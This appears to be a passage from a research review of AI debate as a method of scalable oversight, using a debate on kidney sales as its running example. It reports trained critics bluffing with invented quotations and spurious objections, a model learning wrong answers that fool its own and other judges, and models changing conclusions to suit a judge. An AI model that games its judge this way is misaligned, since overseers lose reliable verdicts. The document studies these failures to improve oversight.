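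Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. Three jurors might each have one false belief, the first that 51 is prime, the second that 57 is, and the third that 91 is. A majority is still right about every number, so Alice can't find one that the jury will get wrong. But if all three jurors learned to test only for division by 2, 3 and 5, they all accept 91 as prime and Alice wins as before.

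A jury can do worse than one judge. If each of eleven jurors independently has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. Debaters who can choose the final question will prefer one where the jury has such a bias. A 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata treats this worst case as crucial, according to Carro and colleagues, who have since tested juries in experiments. By that standard, a jury's average accuracy matters less than whether it fails on some claim that a debater could steer the debate to.

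Adding more AI judges may not help much. *SLMJury* (2026) tested five AI models on judging whether an answer was correct, both individually and in all ten possible three-member juries. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single model (89.55%), because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

Another approach is to require arguments that still work when the judge makes some errors. In a protocol from UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Alice defends a statement and Bob may overrule the judge on a small fraction, ε, of questions. If the judge wrongly accepts 91 as prime, Bob can overrule that answer and Alice loses. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice could give the true total of 31 and still lose if Bob led the debate to 97, which is prime, and reversed the judge's ruling. To win, she needs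 an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of answers. The protocol therefore suits questions where several independent arguments support the true answer.

It is also unclear which questions the fraction should refer to. A judge who errs on 1% of the questions people normally ask may err on most of the questions that trained debaters lead to. A commenter on the post pointed out that Bob might be able to overrule every answer relevant to a topic, since these are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Every possible question about kidney sales would easily fit within 1%. One reply suggests estimating the error rate by giving some questions to teams with more expertise and time. This is useful when extra effort brings people closer to the right answer, but in a moral dispute people may not agree that it has.

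### Computer-checked proof

Mathematics now has a judge that comes close to the one in the theorem. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently. The checker goes through every step, so it can find a flaw without an opponent, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. Barnes and colleagues were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, which is one reason they studied physics puzzles instead.

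Somebody still has to choose the formal statement and read it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A group of physicists later released the Lean code with their own assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post about the release, accepts that the code proves a weaker form of existence, but argues that the official description of the prize problem doesn't allow this form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Rerunning the checker could not settle this dispute, because it is about whether the proved statement matches the announced one.

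The written explanation of a proof can also differ from what the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the proof checked in Lean does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers convinced by the paper were therefore judging a different argument from the one Lean checked.

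Even so, the checker greatly reduces what a reader has to take on trust. OpenAI's written proof for Yang–Mills is 1,147 pages long, but to see what the Lean code establishes, a reader can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses. A formal version of the kidney question would also need definitions, including one of exploitation, and the two advocates would disagree about that definition for many of the same reasons they disagree about the sale.

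## The view that rules shrink the advantage even if some of it moves

A rule can be worth having even when advocates find a way around part of it. People who hold this view expect the tactics left after a ban to be weaker than the banned one, or to be tactics the advocate was already using, so the advocate regains less than the ban took away. Experiments can measure how much advocates regain, and the amount may differ by rule or judge.

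### Four outcomes of one ban

Here is an invented example. In the kidney debate, suppose a skilled advocate can gain 12 percentage points of win rate from emotive wording. The same advocate can gain 9 points from framing, which means choosing among descriptions of the same facts, and 6 points from choosing which objection to press. The rules then ban emotive wording. At least four things could happen:

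1. Speeches are so short that only one means of persuasion fits. The advocate had been using emotive wording, worth 12 points, and switches to framing, worth 9.
2. The advocate had been using all three means, and their effects simply add up. The total falls from 27 points to 15.
3. The advocate puts the freed effort into better framing, which is now worth 14 points. The total falls from 27 to 20.
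4. The neutral tone makes the judge more trusting. Framing is now worth 16 points and the choice of objection 12, so the total rises from 27 to 28.

The displacement rate is the share of the lost advantage that returns through permitted means. Let B be the points the advocate was getting from the banned means, and let P and P′ be the points from permitted means before and after the ban. The rate is

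(P′ − P) / B

| After the ban | Advantage before | Advantage after | Rise in permitted means | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one means fits | 12 | 9 | 9 | 75% |
| The means add up | 27 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Freed effort improves framing | 27 | 20 | 5 | 42% |
| The neutral tone earns trust | 27 | 28 | 13 | 108% |

The ban reduces the advantage whenever less than 100% of it moves to other means of persuasion. When an advocate has room for only one means, the ban makes them use framing all the time instead of never, but they still lose 3 points. The ban backfires only when the neutral tone leads the judge to trust the advocate more, because it then affects how the judge responds as well as what the advocate does.

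To find the rate, a researcher would need to measure the advocate's advantage three times: under the old rules, after an editor removes the emotive wording from the same speeches, and after the advocate has had time to adapt. The drop between the first two measurements is the loss, and any later rise is what adaptation recovers. The edited speeches may already benefit from trust, which would make the loss and recovery harder to separate. Comparing the first and last measurements would still show whether the advantage had shrunk overall.

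### A word limit in a training run

The debate training study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most direct test of a restriction on trained advocates. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems alone. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

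The team compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with training on the known answers, which shows roughly how well training could go. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points available, which is the 45% mentioned earlier. The team warns that its statistics overstate the certainty of this small gain. The larger difference came after accuracy peaked: with the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

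Once the word limit stopped the critic from winning by length, the critic settled on two main strategies. It pointed out steps the solver really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues add that critics used capital letters and insisted that the judge must recognize a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

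This looks like partial displacement. The critic still found easy ways to win, but they were much weaker than sheer length. Peak accuracy was similar under limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, even though the critic was most aggressive at 150, so the extra emphasis seems to have done little damage. The displacement rate can't be calculated from these runs, because nobody measured how much of its advantage the critic lost when the limit first took effect and how much it later recovered.

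There is also some evidence that the critic would not have found a better trick with more training. The team matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Later versions beat earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training. After that, they no longer did so consistently, and the two sides did not appear to be cycling through new tactics. A more capable model might still find a trick that this one missed.

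The remaining tactics worked better against a weaker judge. In one experiment, the team stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and kept its answers under fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the stronger judge. The solver's replies contained capitals and accusations, so debates can still produce good training even when the debaters use such tactics.

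Kenton and colleagues liken the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. The developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so the training has worked if the solver learns to give correct answers, even if the critic lies. This reasoning doesn't apply when people hold a debate to reach a verdict on kidney sales, because the judge who hears the rhetoric also gives the answer.

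### What the restrictions cost

The main drawback of a length limit is that an explanation of a subtle error may not fit, though some valid objections do. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain boundary value was possible. The critic pointed out that the relevant equation has only one real root at that value, when the problem required three, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

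Another experiment suggests that honest explanation was hard for these critics even when they were rewarded for it. The team gave the critic a fixed set of solutions and used the known answers to decide its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. In either case, a critic that can no longer use one misleading tactic has more incentive to find another.

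Some restrictions made things worse. The team asked a solver without a critic to set out its work in numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training with the judge alone and then fell faster. The team guesses that the format took up capacity the solver needed for mathematics. The kidney rules might cause the same problem because they also require arguments in small pieces, although the solver in this experiment had no opponent to attack its arguments.

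### How much the opponent contributes

If debate keeps persuasion in check, a further question is whether the critic needs to be good at winning. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Instead of training models, it used best-of-N selection, in which a system writes several answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. This imitates one effect of training, which is to favor whatever wins.

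For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, for debates with a reply, 20 rebuttals to every critique. Suppose the researchers draw n answers at random from a pool of N, allowing repeats, and keep the best. An answer's rank, r, runs from 1 for the judge's least favorite to N for its favorite. The chance of keeping that answer is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

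With 50 answers and ten draws, the judge's favorite has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers selected critiques the same way, except that they favored those that made the judge rate the solution lowest. This let them increase the pressure on either side separately.

The experiment used 28 questions: programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. Selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval on the programming problems but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on both programming and proofs. A rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs. However, choosing the most persuasive critiques and rebuttals instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

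This may offer some support for partial displacement, since selecting critics for persuasiveness did not noticeably corrupt the results. But the experiment was too small to detect modest effects, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the matter settled. Selection helped on questions where a critic could work out a concrete counterexample, and hurt on one problem where even the best critic could not.

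One successful counterexample persuaded the judge even though the critic had miscalculated the correct answer. The problem asked for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree with N branches of length M. The solver proposed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong. In one critique, the critic tried several small cases and thought they all matched, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic said that with two branches of length one, the average should be 4 but the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, so the formula does fail in this case.

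Kenton and colleagues came to a different conclusion about training the critic. In their early trials, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone. The two results may be compatible, because a fixed critic may be good enough against light pressure, such as best-of-N selection, but not against a solver in training. Best-of-N selection only chooses among answers to one question, whereas a solver in training faces the same critic thousands of times and can learn habits that defeat it on many questions.

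Earlier work had suggested that persuasive skill affects verdicts differently when debaters face an opponent. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AI debaters led judges to more accurate answers when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on a similar task and raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. When they trained advisers to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy did not improve as the advisers became more skilled. An opponent doesn't guarantee good behavior, though. Wells and colleagues saw answers improve during debate training, but critics also learned to win with spurious objections.

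Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast among people. The 16-point gain from reading a debate came from one of their five set-ups. In another, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance, but they became more confident. The advocates in both set-ups had the same abilities, so the presence of an opponent is a plausible reason for the difference.

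Every debate had the same 100-word limit on turns, so the result shows that people can benefit from a restricted debate but doesn't show how much the restriction contributed. The debaters also had no training against these judges. Weaker AI judges, which developers are more likely to use for training, were much less dependable. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% correct before reading the debates to 47.5% afterwards.

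### Persuasion that a rule on style would miss

Length, bold type and capitals are easy to restrict because they are easy to see. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a kind of persuasion that has no such visible features. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made it more likely to produce the kinds of answer it had accepted. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length before answering, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to study.

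After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. Only about 20% were correct, the same as before. The wrong answers that fooled the judge had become shorter on average, and they were neatly laid out but contained bad arithmetic, so a word limit or a ban on emphatic language would not have excluded them.

The errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A Llama model accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring three different models to agree reduced the problem, but the panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%. If advocates can learn to make errors that look right to most judges, they may be able to replace a banned tactic with such errors in the content of their arguments.

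Zhou also worked out how bad this can get. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − a. About 21% of answers were correct at the start, so the limit was 79 percentage points, and training brought the gap to 73.5 points. When the model could reason before answering and got about 84% right, the gap was 8.6 points. A judge's weaknesses therefore matter most when the advocate is often wrong, which is also when people most need supervision to work.

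Giving the judge a rule prevented more wrong answers from being accepted than any attempt to find a tougher judge. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the problem and reject answers it was unsure of, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the same model, with the same text visible, had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a proposed answer apparently biased the judge's calculation toward that answer unless it had already settled on another.

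This rule doesn't depend on predicting tactics, so an advocate has little to switch to. But it works only if the judge can solve the problem, as this judge did 93% of the time without help. In a similar programming test, a much smaller judge became slightly easier to fool when it committed first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone. A judge in the kidney debate could record an opinion before the first speech, but no one could check it, and holding on to it would defeat the purpose of listening. Zhou's experiments had no opposing advocate, and the paper describes debate as a separate mechanism that might expose such errors.

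### Panels of judges

In the jury experiments by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of a majority vote among people rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI panels gained less. Expanding them from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, and forcing three copies of the same model to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers had told some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others to start with a false one. In seven-member panels made up of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas,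 they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time, so discussion was more likely to correct a minority judge than to mislead one.

An advocate can easily win over a panel that tends to follow its majority, because the advocate only has to persuade enough of the judges at the start and the others will follow. Voting without discussion avoids this problem, though not the shared errors that Zhou found.

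### Three measures that can disagree

These studies use different measures of success, and a rule can improve one without improving the others. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict is correct. Answer accuracy is how often the trained system gives a correct answer. The benefit of honesty is how much better an advocate does by arguing for the true answer than for a false one.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should pay more attention to the payoff. They define it as

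log p₁ − log p₀

where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an advocate argues for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an advocate argues for that one instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the payoff is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

A protocol called OpenTrust shows how accuracy can be high even when honesty has no payoff. Under OpenTrust, an AI system chooses any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it picked the correct one more than 90% of the time. Judge accuracy and answer accuracy under OpenTrust would therefore both be above 90%. But a lie would succeed as often as the truth, so the payoff to honesty is zero. The high scores come entirely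 from the system's existing tendency to choose correct answers, and training under this protocol would do nothing to preserve that tendency.

Answer accuracy can also rise a lot while judge accuracy barely changes. Suppose a hypothetical judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If half of a system's answers are correct, the judge is right 55% of the time. Correct answers earn slightly more reward on average, so training may gradually make them more common. Once 90% of the answers are correct, the same judge is right 59% of the time. Arcadia Alignment explains that it measures answer accuracy because the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. That can fail, as it did with Zhou's self-trained model, where training changed which wrong answers the judge saw until the judge accepted nearly all of them.

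In a small trial on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini as judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared the benefit of honesty using a different formula, in which 0 means no benefit and 2 is the maximum. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Letting the judge answer alone and rewarding the advocate for agreeing scored 1.24. Hearing one advocate scored 1.23, and letting the judge question that advocate lowered the score to between 0.28 and 0.37. The questions seem to have given a dishonest advocate more chances to mislead the judge. In debate, the benefit also tended to be higher with more persuasive advocates, although the trial included only five combinations of model and tools.

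Averages like these can hide rare failures, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend examining the lowest payoffs too. A restriction might barely change the average but remove the few cases in which lying helps a debater most.

All three measures require a known correct answer, so researchers can't apply them directly to debates about kidney sales. But the displacement rate requires only win rates, so a researcher could use Suttle and Lillis's random assignment to measure how much a ban on emotive wording narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled advocates, though a rule that makes everyone explain badly would also narrow it.

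## The view that moral argument cannot be separated from rhetoric

Researchers measure how much advantage a ban removes by comparing speeches with and without the banned rhetoric. People who hold this view doubt that a moral argument can be made without rhetoric, because anyone who argues about kidney sales, for example, has to leave out most of the facts, choose which of the rest to put first, and choose what to call the transaction.

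Take two accounts of the same invented sale:

- A bricklayer who owed eight months' wages to a moneylender let a clinic take one of his kidneys for $5,000.
- A woman who had spent four years on dialysis received a kidney from a man who accepted $5,000 for it.

Both are calm, and both could be true. The first invites the judge to ask whether the bricklayer had a choice, and the second what would have happened to the woman otherwise. A longer account could include everybody but would still have to start somewhere. (Experiments on framing test how much such wording changes verdicts.)

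In its modest form, the view is only that every argument must be presented in some way. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't make rules restricting persuasion pointless. A researcher can compare two differently worded accounts of an argument without a neutral third. If judges reach the same verdict from both, the wording has little effect.

In the stronger version of this view, choosing a description is already part of the moral reasoning. Someone who thinks the debt is the first thing to know about the sale has judged that the debt bears on whether the sale is wrong. The two accounts then differ in their merits as well as their presentation, so comparing them no longer isolates the effect of rhetoric.

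### Pursuing effect within the rules

The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006), in *Strategic Maneuvering*, reject a sharp division between reasoning and persuading. Arguers want to settle a disagreement reasonably, but they also want to settle it in their own favor. Strategic maneuvering is the attempt to do both, and it involves three kinds of choice:

- **Topic.** The arguer picks from the points available. An advocate against kidney sales might raise sellers' debts instead of the risks of surgery.
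- **Audience.** The arguer fits the point to the listener. For a judge who cares about personal freedom, the advocate might say that debt takes freedom away.
- **Presentation.** The arguer chooses wording, repetition and figures of speech.

On this account, maneuvering is a fault only when it "derails", meaning that the wish to win leads an arguer to break a rule of reasonable discussion, for example by attacking a position the opponent never took. A fallacy is a derailment of this kind.

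These rules differ from those of a debate protocol. An advocate in the kidney debate could obey all four protocol rules and still misrepresent the opponent. A seller's bitter description of the operation would break the rule on neutral wording, even though it may be reasonable. A protocol can therefore ban harmless maneuvering while allowing derailment.

It can also be hard to tell when an argument has derailed. Suppose an opponent of kidney sales has previously defended paid surrogacy. An advocate of the sales can fairly ask why people may sell one use of the body and not the other. But if the advocate dismisses the objection because of the earlier remark, the same point becomes a fallacy. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think arguers often stretch acceptable moves in this way because nobody wants to look unreasonable. The criteria for derailment also depend on the setting, since citing a law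 may settle a point in court but not in a public debate.

### Who gains from calm speech

Political theorists have had a similar dispute about deliberative democracy, the idea that political decisions gain legitimacy from public reasoning as well as from votes. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted only the force of the better argument to move people in such discussions. Critics replied that this standard favors people who already speak in the approved way.

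The political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but gives their words less weight because of how they speak. As Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, Young argued that a calm tone can itself be a rhetorical device that makes a self-interested claim look neutral. People also tend to direct complaints about a lack of neutrality at groups with less power. Young thought rhetoric could improve a discussion, because a speaker who wants to reach particular listeners has to pay attention to their needs and interests.

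Lynn Sanders makes a related argument in passages that Peter Levine quotes from "Against Deliberation" (1997). She says that some citizens are better than others at making their views sound reasonable, and that some may be ignored however good their reasons are. Better rules of argument don't solve this, since prejudice rarely appears as an argument that can be answered. Levine and Rose Marie Nierras found that many activists from the Global South felt these concerns acutely. But Levine replies that powerful people often refuse to give reasons at all, so demanding reasons can also help those with less power.

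When a transplant surgeon debates a man who sold a kidney, the rule on neutral wording would probably hinder the surgeon very little. When two copies of the same AI model debate, they are equally fluent, so the rule favors neither speaker. It may still favor one position if one side's case depends more on what people went through. It isn't obvious which side's does, since patients waiting for a kidney have painful stories too.

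### Better and worse rhetoric

Even if nobody can remove rhetoric, perhaps judges and rule-writers can still tell good rhetoric from bad. In *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere*, Chambers separates deliberative rhetoric, which makes listeners think about a question, from plebiscitary rhetoric, which aims first at winning support and only then at the merits. The distinction doesn't depend on tone. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is deliberative despite its emotion, and plebiscitary speech may be "cool, calm and dispassionate", as when politicians use polls to find words that trigger the reaction they want.

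A debater rewarded only for the verdict has a plebiscitary motive by design, and training against a fixed judge resembles polling for the words that win votes. Chambers traces the worry about rhetoric to Plato, who objected less to emotion than to speakers who avoid questions. Recursion and cross-examination make questions harder to avoid in debate than they often are in mass politics. But the opponent asks whatever helps its own side, so the judge's own question may go unanswered if neither debater benefits from raising it.

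In *Rhetoric in Democracy* (2010), John Dryzek judges rhetoric by its effects instead of the speaker's aim. Dryzek distinguishes bridging rhetoric, which reaches across divisions, from bonding rhetoric, which rallies people who already agree. Dryzek thinks preferring bridging rhetoric helps but sometimes gives misleading results, and that a better test is whether the rhetoric promotes an effective system of deliberation among competent and reflective people.

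In *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn*, Gormley objects that this test excuses too much. Dryzek judged that the Australian politician Pauline Hanson, who was willing to use racial stereotypes, had made the country more deliberative overall because various neglected viewpoints became clearer in response. Gormley asks why the people Hanson targeted should accept that harm. The test also does little to help a judge during a debate, who can't wait to see how a speech affects society. A designer could apply it to a protocol after many debates, but would need some way to tell whether deliberation had improved.

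### Influence that survives an explanation

Critics of this view can accept that every argument contains rhetoric and still distinguish reasons from influence that a person would reject once they understood it. If a judge learns that an advocate told the bricklayer's story first because judges give too much weight to whatever they hear first, the judge may give the story less weight. If the judge learns instead that the advocate mentioned the moneylender because debt limits a person's choices, the explanation just repeats the argument, so there is no hidden influence to reject.

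Gormley draws a related distinction from Aristotle between persuasion and manipulation. To persuade people, a speaker has to show them grounds for a judgment, and they have to recognize that the speaker is doing so. Manipulation depends on hiding the speaker's intention, as when a speaker makes people indignant without their noticing.

Gormley doesn't think this provides a principle for deciding hard cases, because a manipulator can use every technique that an honest speaker uses. Listeners have to judge the speaker's choices, such as why the speaker picked this example or gave that fact so much weight. This is hard for a judge facing a system trained to win the judge's vote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it favors clear rules where the lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation, and debate training creates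 such incentives.

The explanation test works best when the judge can picture the argument without the suspect influence. A judge can easily imagine the bricklayer's story coming second or appearing only once. But a judge who learns that the advocate wrote "let a clinic take" for effect can't consider the sale without describing it in some way. The judge can only choose another description, and the opponent will be ready to supply one.

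Emotion is a harder case. Suppose the bricklayer tells the judge that he would have signed anything once the moneylender started waiting outside his daughter's school. The judge feels pity and decides against kidney sales. The advocate then admits to choosing the bricklayer from 200 sellers because his account was the most moving.

The judge can consider the story because it shows what "financial pressure" meant for one seller. Someone who feels nothing on hearing it may not understand how bad the seller's situation was. Gormley takes Aristotle to mean that suitable emotions help people see why a situation matters. Aristotle also warned speakers against stirring up pity to mislead a jury, which he compared to making a ruler crooked before using it.

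Disclosure does give the judge a reason not to treat the bricklayer as typical. If 190 of the 200 sellers faced little pressure, his case is weak evidence about the average sale, though it still shows that some sellers could hardly refuse. Someone who thinks the law should protect the most vulnerable seller may say that the pity was appropriate, while someone who wants to weigh all the benefits and harms may say that it made one person count for too much. They could know exactly how the advocate influenced them and still disagree about whether that influence was legitimate, because the answer depends on part of the moral question being debated.

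This is the strongest support for the fourth view, but it doesn't make every kind of influence a matter of moral opinion. Neither person would defend the advocate for inventing the daughter, and both could agree that the story shouldn't count for more just because it came first.

### Measuring influence without an agreed answer

Researchers could check verdicts on the detective stories against the known culprit. Suppose instead that half of the judges in the kidney debate oppose sales at the start and 65% oppose them at the end. The observed change is

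change in verdicts = effect of reasons + effect of rhetoric = 15 percentage points

but the result doesn't show how to divide the 15 points. Twelve might come from reasons and three from rhetoric, or the other way around. If the two interact, even this simple sum is wrong. Kenton and colleagues, who warned that judges may struggle with plausible reasoning in subjective matters, list debate training on tasks without automatic evaluation as future work.

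In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI debaters do better when defending positions they already hold, which they could measure without knowing which positions were correct. This matters because debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, and a debater who believes a false claim isn't lying.

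The researchers collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four AI models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its position. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. "Belief" here therefore means a stable answer, which the researchers acknowledge is a relatively weak measure.

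Before some debates, researchers let a model choose which side to defend and described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's position, such as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their positions much more often than when they had no description of the judge. This is an extreme form of fitting an argument to the audience, since the models changed their conclusions as well as their wording.

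The actual judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions to be objective. To compare debaters, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system also used in chess. If debaters A and B have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own positions. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without knowing which side it believed, it tended to rate those against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and examples.

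Carro and colleagues see the higher ratings as support for debate's premise about lies. They suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, but they don't know whether this idea from human psychology applies to AI.

Another possibility is that the judge shared the debaters' views. The questions included whether a judge should take a bribe and whether to joke about a shopper's height. If all the models oppose the bribe, the debater who argues against it starts with an advantage. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it, with 84.5% agreement. The researchers also infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Testing whether conviction helps would require questions on which a debater and the judge hold opposite positions.

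The study also found that when debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. In the detective-story experiment, the side accusing the culprit had done better when it spoke first, so a fixed speaking order may not favor the same side in every setting.

### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers can also change something about a debate that should not affect its merits, most simply by paraphrasing the arguments, and see whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made such changes to descriptions of moral conflicts. Surface edits changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, but the verdicts varied 4–13% of the time anyway, so those edits had no clear effect. Adding persuasion cues changed 10.8% of verdicts, and describing the conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%.

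In one case, the narrator had ended by asking whether they were in the wrong. When the researchers replaced this question with a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong, three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. This might be a mistake, or the models might reasonably have treated the statement as a sign that the narrator lacked remorse, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that rhetoric was responsible. A judge could also reach the same verdict in every wording and still be unfair, for example because it is biased against kidney sellers. Carro and colleagues dropped 155 of their 300 questions for inconsistency, which may have removed many of those on which presentation matters most.

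Swapping roles tests whether a position wins regardless of who defends it. A high rate of agreement suggests that the advocates' relative skill matters little, but a judge who ignored the debate and always picked the same position would score 100%. A judge who tossed a coin for each of 24 verdicts would agree with the majority of those verdicts about 58% of the time on average. If swapping changes the verdict, one advocate may have been better at rhetoric or may have found better reasons.

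Another test is to hold two debates that divide the same question into different sub-claims, then compare the verdicts. One debate might divide the kidney question into consent and medical risk, and another into benefits to patients and effects on the poor. If the verdicts differ, the choice of sub-claims probably mattered, but the second debate may have included something important that the first left out. Even if the verdicts agree, both debates may have left out the same thing, such as the effect of sales on unpaid donation.

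Whether debaters answer simultaneously or take turns can also affect how readily they change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and try to agree on who was at fault. The models had no assigned sides and no separate judge. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only six debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to adopt verdicts it had already seen. Because the dilemmas had no agreed answers, the experiment couldn't show which format produced better verdicts.

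The researchers also looked at the values the models cited, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap in these values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when the models never agreed. One model may have persuaded the other, or the model that gave in may have borrowed reasons to fit its new verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell apart from rhetoric that justifies a conclusion. It adds that studies of AI debate on ambiguous moral questions have not examined whether the verdicts are justifiable.

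Endorsement after disclosure is the closest test for influence that a judge would reject. After the verdict, the judge learns which facts each advocate left out, why the advocates chose their examples and how else they could have described the case, and then decides again. A judge who keeps the first verdict may endorse the reasons for it, or may not want to admit a mistake. Giving a second group of judges the same information before they decide would help distinguish these explanations.

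Disclosure can also mislead by making judges too suspicious. If an opponent describes the bricklayer's testimony as a trick to gain sympathy, the judge may ignore what it revealed about his choices. A neutral person could explain both advocates' rhetorical choices instead, but would still have to decide which ones to mention.

Any of these tests would become less reliable if advocates were rewarded for passing it, an instance of Goodhart's law. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the model's own comparisons of its arguments as the reward, and concluded that training can improve consistency without improving moral judgment. Similarly, an advocate rewarded when verdicts stay the same after its arguments are paraphrased could learn to appeal to a bias that doesn't depend on wording.

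## Who decides how the question is broken up

Under the second kidney rule, each advocate chooses the sub-claims that stand in for the question. An advocate who chooses cleverly might win without saying anything false.

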